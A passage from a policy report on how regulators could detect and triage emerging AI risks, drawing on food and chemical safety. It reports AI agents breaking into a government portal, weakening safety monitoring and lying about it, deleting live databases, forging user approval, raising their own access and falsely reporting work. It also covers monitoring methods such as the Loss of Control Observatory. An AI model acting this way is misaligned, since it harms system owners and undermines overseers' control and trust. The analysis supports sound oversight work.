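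If the reporting periods had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California. OpenAI would have missed all three, but probably none of them applied. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below California's threshold. New York's law was not yet in force. The AI Act excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the portal was in Australia.

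Even a report that met California's deadline might not have reached the victim. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to foreign governments, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

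Waiting for the facts, though reasonable, did not produce an accurate report. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in the later account that Gibson quotes, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Services Australia therefore waited four weeks for a message that was wrong on an important point, since an agency has to replace stolen credentials. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

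For cases like this, a developer should have 72 hours to tell both the owner of the affected system and a named authority in that country. The first report can be brief, as long as the developer has to correct and complete it later. Because this deadline starts on discovery, it would not have shortened the first 54 days, so developers should also have to review their agents' records within a set time.

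### What companies disclose by choice

Much of what outsiders know about misbehaving AI agents comes from companies that had no clear duty to reveal it. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Fortune reported that it had published 19 cases by the middle of that month. According to ABC News, OpenAI then described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so.

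That last case comes close to California's reporting trigger for models that deceive their developers. But OpenAI has to report it only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI makes that judgement first. DuPont had the same freedom to decide what counted as a substantial risk.

Voluntary disclosure is valuable because it includes incidents too small or too unusual to meet any legal definition. But it cannot show which company has the safest agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving the country's government systems and found none. OpenAI's search uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's may have been as thorough, but outsiders can't compare the two. If customers and politicians judge companies by the number of incidents they publish, the company that searches hardest will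 look worst. A regulator should ask how each company searched, how many records it covered and what it looked for.

### Who gets to read the reports

Companies have fair reasons to keep some reports confidential. A description of how an agent broke into a server can help the next attacker, and test results can reveal how a developer trains its models.

California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can receive the reports, though passages that companies regard as trade secrets may be removed. The state will publish a summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. If the summaries give only the number of incidents, other developers will not learn what to look for in their own models.

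European chemical law takes a more useful approach by giving regulators earlier and fuller access than the public. Authorities can see study notices from the start, including the confidential parts. The public sees a notice only once the company has submitted the matching dossier, and confidential details stay hidden. In an emergency, EFSA and ECHA can disclose confidential information when essential to protect health. An AI regulator could do the same, and publish the general method of an attack once the owners of affected systems have fixed them.

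Secrecy can also last longer than it needs to. When EPA described the three inhalation studies that DuPont had failed to report, it could not name the chemicals because the company had claimed their identities as confidential business information. A confidentiality claim about an AI hazard should expire unless the company renews it and gives reasons.

### Employees and outside evaluators

EPA learned about PFOA from a lawyer who had sued DuPont. Employees had known for two decades, including a company doctor who was "disturbed" by how many workers had borderline liver results. A safe way to contact EPA might have shortened the delay, although we can't know whether anyone would have used it.

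SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work has weaker protection. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which is a high threshold. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August would probably have had to rely on other laws.

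The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators who report a danger or help a government investigation. Yet these evaluators depend on developers for future contracts and access to new models. Before California passed the law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators.

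A register of tests would help evaluators too. They would file notices and results as a routine legal requirement, rather than having to contact the regulator unprompted and in effect accuse a client. The law should still forbid developers from ending a contract or withdrawing access in retaliation, and should cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents a report to the regulator.

### Too many reports, and other objections

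Companies that fear a penalty may report everything, and important signals can then get lost. Judging by the numbers so far, this does not seem close to happening. Even if OpenAI had filed a separate report for each organisation it contacted, it would have filed little more than a hundred, whereas the European food alert network handled over 10,000 notifications in 2025.

The vagueness that New York's governor criticised is a better objection, because a company that cannot tell what it must report will report too much or too little. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing worked examples. The table gives examples for the four Australian websites in OpenAI's apology, using a rule based on what an agent did, whether or not anyone was harmed.

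| Website | What OpenAI's models did | Suggested duty |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones | Report within 72 hours |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to query a reporting system | Report within 72 hours, because the owner has to replace the key |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Retrieved configuration data and logs through a public tool that supplies its own credentials | Include in a monthly summary |
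| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public data and failed to bypass access controls | Include in a monthly summary, as a near miss |

Developers also complain that rules differ from place to place, and the White House has sought to limit state AI laws. New York, for example, requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days. New York's law partly addresses the problem because the new office that runs it can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Regulators could also agree on a single form and apply the shortest deadline everywhere.

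Industry's position has shifted. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. They may be sincere, but this commits them to little until somebody has written the definitions.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies incriminate themselves by reporting honestly. OpenAI has faced calls for prosecution over a breach that nobody else had noticed, and other companies' lawyers will have taken note. A regulator can promise not to penalise a company for an incident that it reports fully and on time, while heavily penalising late or misleading reports. Victims should keep their right to sue even when the regulator imposes no penalty.

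Such a promise needs careful drafting. In 1991 EPA invited chemical companies to disclose risks they had failed to report in exchange for limited penalties, and several paid $1 million each. DuPont, which took part, later argued that the deal had waived EPA's right to punish it for not reporting the contaminated tap water. The judge found the agreement very hard to understand, and EPA dropped its claim for penalties on that count after 1996. An AI amnesty should cover only the incidents that a company lists individually, and should state that the company must still report everything else.

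## Finding signals in public reports, incidents and markets

Some signals reach a regulator without going through the companies involved, so those companies cannot withhold them. For example, a doctor notices several patients with the same rare disease, or a user posts a screenshot of an AI agent ignoring an order. Most of these signals mean nothing, and somebody has to be looking in the right place to spot the few that matter.

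### Popcorn workers and butter flavouring

In May 2000 a doctor told Missouri's health department about eight people with severe, irreversible lung damage who had all worked at the same microwave popcorn factory. They appeared to have bronchiolitis obliterans, a very rare disease that scars the smallest airways. Four were waiting for lung transplants. That November the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tested 117 current workers and found airway obstruction at 3.3 times the expected rate, and at 10.8 times the expected rate among those who had never smoked. Obstruction was more common in workers who had inhaled more diacetyl, a chemical that gives artificial butter its flavour.

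US regulators regarded diacetyl as safe to eat, but that was little evidence that workers could safely inhale it from a heated tank all day. The doctor could see the cluster because the disease is so rare. If diacetyl had caused ordinary asthma, eight cases in one factory might have looked like coincidence. AI harms that add to a common problem, such as online fraud, will be just as hard to spot from a cluster of cases.

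NIOSH had investigated an earlier cluster in the mid-1980s, when two young workers at an Indiana plant that made flavoured baking mixes developed similar lung disease, but it did not find the cause. After the Missouri cases, it warned employers in December 2003 about flavourings in general, but cases still appeared in other trades. California found them among flavour makers from 2004, Dutch researchers found them at a factory that produced diacetyl, and in 2013 investigators described two at a Texas coffee plant. Once NIOSH suspected diacetyl, an agency could have listed every trade that used it and tested those workers' lungs.

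Coding agents show a similar pattern. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes how an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. That December, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, which caused a 13-hour outage. Google's Antigravity erased a user's entire drive when asked to clear a cache. In each case, an agent had the power to delete important data or systems. A regulator should file incidents by cause as well as by product, so that after the first case it can check which other products give agents the same power.

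### Horsemeat and the price of beef

On 15 January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that it had found horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burgers. One burger, sold by Tesco, contained 29% horsemeat relative to its beef content. EU countries then ran 4,144 tests for horse in products sold as beef, and 193 (4.7%) were positive.

The fraud had an obvious motive. Beef had become expensive, and supermarkets were pressing suppliers for cheap products after the financial crisis. Horse meat cost far less, and its supply was growing, since Irish slaughterhouses killed roughly ten times as many horses in 2012 as in 2008. Food safety agencies could have looked up all of this, but few thought of prices and slaughter figures as safety data. Chris Elliott, a food scientist at Queen's University Belfast who reviewed the scandal for the British government, urged buyers in his 2014 report to be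 suspicious of prices well below the market rate. He also called for a food crime unit and better sharing of intelligence.

A price gap alone is weak evidence of fraud. Horse is usually cheaper than beef, and most price rises don't lead to fraud, so people would soon ignore an agency that issued a warning about every gap. But tracking prices is an inexpensive way for an agency to decide what to test. A DNA test for horse is quick, and testing a few dozen burgers was enough to expose the fraud.

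### Why news scanning disappoints

Health and food agencies use software to search more news than their staff could read. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs MedISys, which collects articles from thousands of websites in dozens of languages, sorts them by combinations of keywords, and alerts users when a topic gets unusually heavy coverage. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the World Health Organization has led since 2017, builds on the same technology and lets analysts in different countries flag and discuss articles. On 31 December 2019 EIOS picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO's office in China found the city health commission's notice the same day.

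When Donohoe and colleagues reviewed EFSA's procedure in 2018, they found that such tools often flagged too much irrelevant material or missed too much that was relevant. Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. Suppose that 10,000 articles arrive each day and five of them matter. A broad filter that catches four of the five and lets through 1% of the rest gives the analyst 104 articles to read, 100 of them irrelevant. Narrower keywords shorten the list, but a new risk often has no keyword yet. Nobody would have searched for "diacetyl" before 2000, and software that detects surges in coverage would have missed a single local story about popcorn workers. The Wuhan report was easier to catch because epidemiologists always watch for pneumonia of unknown cause.

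Language models can relax this trade-off, since they judge what a whole text is about and don't depend on exact words.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The best-documented system of this kind for AI searches the social network X for posts in which users show an AI system acting against their wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs this Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports what it found between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics thought many of the tests were contrived.

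| Step | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search for posts that mention AI, contain words about scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model discards clearly unrelated posts and keeps borderline ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and images, scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and picks the lower score when unsure. Posts need at least 5 to pass. | 895 posts |
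| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, and the researchers check 14 events that went viral | 698 incidents |

The study avoids the problem with keyword filters by applying a loose filter that rarely misses anything, then a strict one. Its summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", although at that stage nobody had established that each post contained a genuine transcript.

Most of the 698 incidents were minor. In all, 516 received the lowest passing score, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In other incidents, an agent forged a message from its user approving the release of a website, another changed its own access from read-only to write, and a coding assistant claimed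 to have saved files when it hadn't. The term "loss of control" overstates that last case, and the researchers accept that many of the more harmful accidents may have come from incompetence.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. This is a good result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one post in 200 in the full set passed by scoring 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, it would make 183 errors, a fifth of all the posts that passed. A regulator copying the method should have people check a random sample of the accepted posts and a larger one of the rejected posts.

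### Is the behaviour becoming more common?

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. Part of this could simply reflect more people posting about the subject, so Shaffer Shane's team compared it with the number of posts that passed pre-screening. Those rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Dividing one by the other gives

4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9

so the number of incidents per post on the subject roughly tripled.

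This adjustment does not correct for growth in the use of AI agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came out during the period, as did several models built for longer tasks. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, the rate of misbehaviour per task would be about the same. Only developers know how many tasks their agents perform. Users may also have learned to post better screenshots, which would raise the share of posts that pass. But the adjustment may also remove too much, because shocking incidents make people talk about the subject and so cause some of the 1.7-fold rise. The true increase could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.9-fold.

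The raw count still matters to a regulator. If agents misbehave at the same rate but do three times as much work, more people suffer the consequences, which is the wider-reach trigger. The regulator also needs the rate per task to choose a remedy. A rising rate points to a problem with the models, while a steady rate with growing use makes a stronger case for limiting what agents may do without approval.

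In August 2026, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* reported more than 300 cases for July. In one, an agent bumped another gym member off a waiting list, without being asked, to get its user into a morning class. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the July count as 306, up 93.67%, which implies about 158 in June.

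Some headlines called July's 306 incidents a record, which is doubtful because they come to 9.9 a day, and the Observatory had already counted 10.0 a day in the month to 12 March. Unless it had changed its method, the rate fell after early spring and returned to about the same level in July. News reports also differ on the running total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 alone, while Daily News gives 1,664 as the total to August. A regulator that publishes such counts should show the whole series and recalculate earlier months whenever it changes the model or the search terms.

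### Incident databases

The OECD runs an incident monitor that collects news articles automatically and uses AI to classify them. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards around September 2026. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, had reached incident number 1,697 and report number 7,977, or nearly five reports per incident.

The tenfold difference is weak evidence of how much harm each has found, because they count different things. The OECD monitor includes events that might lead to harm, and has listed a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats. Grouping articles by event removes some duplicates, but it can also hide many separate events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) treats the news coverage of the Observatory's July figures as a single incident, so more than 300 events became one entry.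 Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers news stories from March that apparently described the Observatory's first study, so a total of such entries is partly a count of press releases.

The AI Incident Database is slower and smaller than the Observatory. Atherton (2025) lists 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025, and notes that some of the events had come to light late or had waited to be processed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X. They attribute this to its dependence on news, because journalists prefer to cover deaths, large losses and human stories rather than a coding agent's deceptive report about a bug. The database does cover some harms that the Observatory leaves out. For example, incident 1,697 concerns a police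 officer in California who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners.

News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming safer, because both depend on what editors choose to cover.

A narrower list may be more useful for spotting repeated incidents. *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live timeline by the cybersecurity blog Hackmageddon, sorts incidents by company, agent, technique and how the agent got in. Sorting by the last two is close to sorting by cause, which would have linked the deleted-database incidents.

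All these lists cover only what somebody outside the companies noticed or a company chose to publish. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, notes that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Most would reach a regulator only if companies were required to report them.

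### Looking for traces that nobody reports

An agent that has escaped its user's control may leave traces even if nobody posts about it. Investigators already piece together traces from public data to track weapons programmes, a practice called open-source intelligence. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace by how easily outsiders could monitor them and how much they would reveal.

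Only two kinds rated high on both counts: users' transcripts, which the Observatory collects, and work out of proportion to the task, such as very sophisticated methods used for a trivial purpose. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government portal to look up a spending figure would fit that second description.

It is harder to detect an AI agent copying itself. An agent that copies itself to a new server may need a web address and a security certificate, and public logs record new certificates. But millions of ordinary servers leave the same traces, and Bollinger and colleagues rate this kind of monitoring as hard without a regulator's access to data.

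The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, since an agent using such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. The study claims that outsiders can do this without privileged access, but it also says that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the traffic, which is more convincing. A regulator would need a legal power or an agreement to get the data, and would still miss agents that run downloaded models on private computers. None of these methods has been tested in practice, because nobody has confirmed a case of the kind they are meant to detect.

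Bollinger and colleagues also suggest watching the people who supervise agents. As an agent proves useful, its users check its work less and let it make decisions they never meant to delegate. A regulator could ask hospitals or banks how often staff reject an agent's proposals, and treat a steep fall as a signal unless the agent's accuracy has improved enough to explain it.

To help monitors decide what to look for, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a distinction from military intelligence. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators:

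- **Scheming:** pursuing other goals while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or influencing operators.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through lies or omissions.
- **Self-preservation:** resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or computing without permission.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but causes harm in new situations.
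- **Drift:** slowly losing safe behaviour during use.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels runs from 0 (nothing observed) to 5 (control has failed and nobody can restore it). The scale proved hard to apply in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* found five of the seven indicators in these incidents and rated them Level 2, although the scale lists three or more indicators in a single case under Level 4. The lower rating may be right, because the behaviours were spread over several incidents, all of which began in tests. But an outsider can't tell which rule decided the rating, and different analysts could easily reach different levels.

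### Market signals worth watching

Beef prices showed a motive for fraud, and horse slaughter figures showed the means. AI markets can provide similar evidence, mostly about the wider-reach trigger. None of the signals below has a record of predicting AI harm, so each should prompt a test or an inquiry before anyone issues a warning.

**The cost of a dangerous task.** Once testers know a model can do something dangerous, they can record what each success costs and repeat the test on cheaper models. In March 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of matching a benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. A task that costs $1,000 now would cost $111 after a year at the slower rate and about $1 at the faster one. Because the range is so wide, the regulator has to measure the price of each dangerous task separately.

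In July 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, from about €60 a month, and FraudGPT for $200. Such adverts show what criminals want and can afford. Many of these products are poor or do not exist, so police need to test a product before a regulator relies on its advert.

Brokers pay for unknown flaws that let a buyer break into phones and computers. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones, up from at most $3 million in 2019. The rise suggests that such flaws had become harder to find. A sharp fall in prices across many kinds of software might mean that AI had made flaws easy to find, though a broker could also cut prices because it had lost customers.

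The number of reported flaws is a worse guide. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Anyone counting reports would have mistaken this for a leap in AI hacking, so regulators should count only flaws that the maintainers have confirmed.

**Insurance terms.** The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers often see losses before the public does, but they also exclude risks they can't price. Insurance supervisors could ask for the number of AI claims by industry, which would be more informative than exclusions because it could show which targets are most vulnerable.

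Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor and moderately revealing. If hospitals start buying AI agents that can change prescriptions, their tenders may appear months before the agents are in use. Private companies rarely publish such records, so they are most useful for monitoring the public sector.

Share prices are less useful. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% a week later. Investors reacted later than anyone who had tested the model, and they were worried about demand for chips.

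The delays in the table run from the event to a usable signal. Several are rough judgements because few of these sources publish delay figures.

| Source | What it catches | Typical delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other professionals | Clusters of unusual harm | Months to years | Misses harm that looks ordinary |
| News scanning (MedISys, EIOS) | Events that match known keywords | Hours to days after publication | Favours familiar risks and places with active media |
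| User posts (Loss of Control Observatory) | Agents that visibly disobey or mislead users | Minutes after a post in principle, weeks for published counts | Users of X, especially programmers |
| OECD incident monitor | Newsworthy incidents and warnings | About a day after the news | Media interest; one entry can hide hundreds of events |
| AI Incident Database | A wide range of harm, including human misuse | Days to months | Media interest and volunteers' time |
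| Network traces | Agents that copy themselves or make unexpected connections | Unknown, since nobody has tested it on a real case | Misses agents on private computers |
| Prices, insurance and purchases | Motives, falling costs and growing use | May come months before any harm | Many innocent causes |

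## Sorting signals: criteria, scores and thresholds

Tests, company reports and public sources bring in far more signals than a regulator can assess properly, so someone has to decide which to examine first. Food and chemical agencies use several schemes for this, which share many criteria but combine them very differently.

| Scheme | Criteria | How the agency combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
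| EFSA, emerging risks | Novelty, soundness, imminence, scale, severity | Experts vote, discuss and agree | A verdict on each topic |
| RIVM, chemicals | Severity or hazard, likelihood, use or exposure | Multiplies scores for workers, adds them for consumers | A priority list |
| EU early warning system, chemicals | Urgency, severity, scale, uncertainty | Agencies are still working out the thresholds | A yearly report |
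| FDA, chemicals already in food | Toxicity, change in exposure, use in food for susceptible groups, new science | Averages four scores | A ranked list for the yearly work plan |

### EFSA's briefing notes

Members of EFSA's networks write up a signal on a standard form called a briefing note. *EFSA Emerging Risks Identification System* (Bottex, 2023) shows the template. The member names the organism or chemical, the food it occurs in, its route of transmission, the trends behind it and how urgent the issue is. A summary of at most 500 characters covers the issue, its relevance to EFSA and the harm it could do.

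Experts then consider five criteria, which Donohoe and colleagues list as novelty, soundness (how good the evidence is), imminence (how soon harm could come), scale and severity. In their 2018 review, Donohoe and colleagues suggested defining levels and weights for each. Without defined levels, experts may rate the scale of the same harm differently.

Before each meeting, the national experts circulate the notes in confidence in their own countries to collect more evidence, according to EFSA's terms of reference for the network. They also fill in a survey with three yes-or-no questions based on the definition of an emerging risk (is the hazard new, has exposure increased, is there a new target group?) and a final question on whether the topic is an emerging risk. The table combines the votes reported in *Results of the 12th Survey on Draft Briefing Notes* (Elsersawy and Georgiev, 2026) with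 the network's June 2026 verdicts.

| Topic | Exposure has increased | Emerging risk: yes / no / more information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert mortality nodavirus | 9 of 17 | 7 / 1 / 9 | Emerging risk |
| Hydrocyanic acid in nuts and seeds | 11 of 18 | 2 / 6 / 10 | Further information needed |
| New ways of removing mould toxins | 6 of 20 | 4 / 10 / 6 | Not an emerging risk |
| Probiotics and similar products in food | 9 of 16 | 4 / 2 / 10 | Further information needed under increased concern |
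| Hepatitis A in berries | 10 of 17 | 4 / 7 / 6 | Not an emerging risk |
| Pesticides in clouds | 13 of 18 | 4 / 4 / 10 | Further information needed |
| Insects that carry vaccines | 8 of 16 | 5 / 2 / 9 | Further information needed |
| *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite | 11 of 16 | 6 / 3 / 7 | Further information needed under increased concern |

The experts' overall verdicts did not follow from their answers to the separate questions. Increased exposure to a known hazard is one of the grounds in EFSA's definition of an emerging risk. Thirteen of 18 experts thought that clouds increased people's exposure to pesticides, but only four called this an emerging risk. The definition requires the exposure to be "significant", and the survey gives no figure for that.

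The nodavirus verdict is also hard to derive from the votes. Most experts wanted more information, and EFSA's staff suggested "further information needed" because the evidence linking the virus to eye disease was weak. But the network called it an emerging risk, partly because of the remaining gaps in knowledge, while similar gaps led to "further information needed" for the vaccine-carrying insects. The network may have been right both times, since a virus that has apparently begun to infect people deserves early attention. But another panel could not reproduce the nodavirus decision, because no written rule led to it.

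In 2023 the network's verdicts differed from the experts' votes more often. Only three of the seven notes that Bottex reports ended with the verdict that most experts had favoured. Six of ten experts thought old explosives in the Baltic Sea were an emerging risk, but the network settled on "further information needed". On ethanol as a treatment to protect crops from drought, the experts' most common answer was "more information", but the network closed the topic because the risk was "still hypothetical".

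Discussion can also reverse a decision to dismiss a signal. US authorities had reported 393 illnesses in 39 states linked to a product containing tara flour, which is made from a South American plant. EFSA first classified the flour as not an emerging risk, then changed this to "further information needed" after the meeting, because nobody knew whether the flour itself or a contaminant had caused the illnesses.

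### The trial of live voting

In October 2025 the network tried a more systematic method, which members had asked for. Experts from Denmark, Hungary, France, Ireland and Belgium had drafted criteria with EFSA, including novelty, size of the risk, likelihood and reliability of the evidence. Members scored them during the meeting with Mentimeter, an online voting tool.

The minutes of EFSA's *34th Emerging Risks Exchange Network meeting* (2025) list several problems with voting during the meeting. People who can see the results before voting closes may follow the majority. Members normally consult specialists at home before answering a survey, but in the room they had to rely on what they had prepared. Voting separately on each topic also left less time for discussion. The network welcomed the structure but suggested putting the questions into the survey beforehand, so that members could spend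 the meeting on the difficult points. The survey results from the following June still contain no scores for likelihood or reliability.

An AI panel can avoid the first problem by voting privately, revealing the results only when everyone has voted, discussing the differences and then voting privately again. It should keep both sets of votes to see how much the discussion changed them.

Even with the new criteria, ten of the eleven signals and updates at the October meeting were classed as "further information needed". Because the label covered nearly everything, it didn't help in deciding what to do next. In June 2026 the network began to divide the category, placing probiotics and *Cryptosporidium* in a new class, "further information needed under increased concern". For probiotics, EFSA cited growing exposure, increasingly complex products and a lack of information about what is on sale.

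The new class is a good idea because some undecided topics can be much more worrying than others. But probiotics got the label while vaccine-carrying insects did not, even though the votes on the two were almost the same. The label also has no deadline. For AI, "increased concern" should mean that someone must run a specific test within, say, 30 days, and that the signal goes to a senior official if the results are late.

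### How RIVM and the EU sort chemicals

*An approach to identify, prioritise and provide regulatory follow-up actions* (Soeteman-Hernández, Hogendoorn and colleagues, 2018) sets out RIVM's three steps for handling signals. First, staff collect signals from research, news, complaints and monitoring data, and experts reject those that do not fit any type of new or emerging risk. Second, staff check whether regulators have already acted on the concern. If so, the signal can go to inspectors. If not, staff gather data on hazard and exposure, calculate a score and ask an expert group whether the chemical causes the effect. Third, the authorities compare ways of reducing the risk.

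P-phenylenediamine, a chemical in hair dyes and henna tattoos that can cause skin allergies, went through all three steps. It was already heavily regulated when RIVM picked it up in 2015, but workers and consumers were still exposed to too much of it. RIVM would have missed this signal if it had closed every signal about a regulated chemical. The Dutch authorities proposed a common EU classification, a new review of cosmetics containing the chemical, and limits or a ban in textiles, tattoos and permanent make-up.

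RIVM's scoring differs between groups. For workers, whose exposure is often unknown, it uses

priority = severity × likelihood × use

where likelihood reflects the evidence that the effect occurs, and use covers whether companies make or use the chemical. For consumers it adds:

risk = (classification + potency) + exposure

Classification reflects the type of harm, with cancer and genetic damage ranked highest, and potency reflects how little of the chemical can cause harm. The exposure score is itself three numbers multiplied together, one of which is how often people use the product. RIVM is now developing other methods, and Palmen and Kettelarij found that the available methods differ in purpose, workload and the data they need.

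The new EU early warning system will collect signals from EU agencies and from member states that choose to contribute. Each signal will come with details of the substance, the concern and the evidence. Agencies will judge it by urgency, severity, scale and uncertainty. Listing uncertainty separately is sensible because it separates how bad the harm would be from how sure we are about it. According to EFSA, one difficulty for the first round is deciding how strong a signal must be to be included. The agencies will report once a year, which would be too slow for AI.

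The colours in EFSA's slow scan could easily mislead an outsider. Green means that existing work covers a signal, amber that staff are still analysing it, and red that EFSA will not consider it further. Because red does not indicate danger here, an AI regulator that uses colours should choose different ones to show workload.

### The FDA's scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most explicit scheme of the four and published the final version on 12 May 2026. According to its website, staff first decide whether a signal needs urgent action, a full assessment or only monitoring. Specialists then score the chemicals that are ready for assessment from 1 to 9, and those with the highest scores go into the yearly work plan.

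*FDA Releases Final Documents for Food Chemical Safety Post-Market Assessment Program* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists what earns a chemical a top score: possible severe effects such as cancer, rising consumption, presence in food for susceptible groups such as infants, and new science that could change an earlier conclusion. Toxicity has seven parts, including effects on nerves, reproduction and the immune system. The worst result sets the toxicity score, so better results on the other parts don't lower it.

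The four scores count equally. The draft, FDA's *Tool for the Prioritization of Food Chemicals for Post-Market Assessment* (2025), gives the example of a "Chemical Y" with scores of 9, 3, 9 and 3:

(9 + 3 + 9 + 3) / 4 = 6

The draft also scored chemicals on outside attention, other governments' decisions and public confidence. Chemical Y averaged 6.3 on these three criteria, and its final score of 6.2 was the mean of that average and its health score. Under this formula, a chemical with a health score of 3 could have reached 6 by averaging 9 on the other three criteria. One of the main recommendations from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest was to give health more weight (CSPI, 2025), and a peer reviewer agreed with public comments that social media campaigns could manipulate the score. The FDA dropped all three criteria from the formula, though it still considers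 aspects of them during triage.

Politics may still influence which chemicals come first. Bergeson and Hutton point out that the first two reassessments announced with the tool, of the additives BHT and azodicarbonamide, fit the health secretary's agenda. Both additives had already attracted scrutiny for years, so their selection is weak evidence of political interference. An AI regulator should keep publicity out of its scores. A screenshot seen by millions of people may need a quick public answer, which the press office should give.

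FDA (2026) describes several other choices in its reply to peer reviewers, and three of them matter for AI:

- **Missing data.** In trials, poorly studied chemicals got somewhat inflated scores, because "unknown" counted as a moderate 5. The FDA now adds a score based on the chemical's structure. An AI regulator could use the results of models with similar general ability when a developer supplies no tests.
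- **Exceptions.** New evidence that a food chemical causes cancer bypasses the ranking.
- **Change in exposure.** The FDA scores the change and ignores the level, because it has already approved uses that keep most additives within a safe intake. Nobody has set a safe level of access to AI capabilities, so an AI regulator has to score the level itself.

The FDA also tested different weights and found that high-scoring chemicals still scored high. The choice of weights therefore matters little, but the ranking could still be wrong. The FDA will not publish the scores, partly because people might think badly of a chemical merely for having one. If an AI regulator published its scores after closing each case, outsiders could check whether it applies its scale consistently.

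### Criteria and scales for AI

The scheme below takes most of its criteria from EFSA and the EU system, and its use of levels described in words from the FDA. It leaves out novelty as a criterion because two of the three triggers for AI involve known capabilities.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
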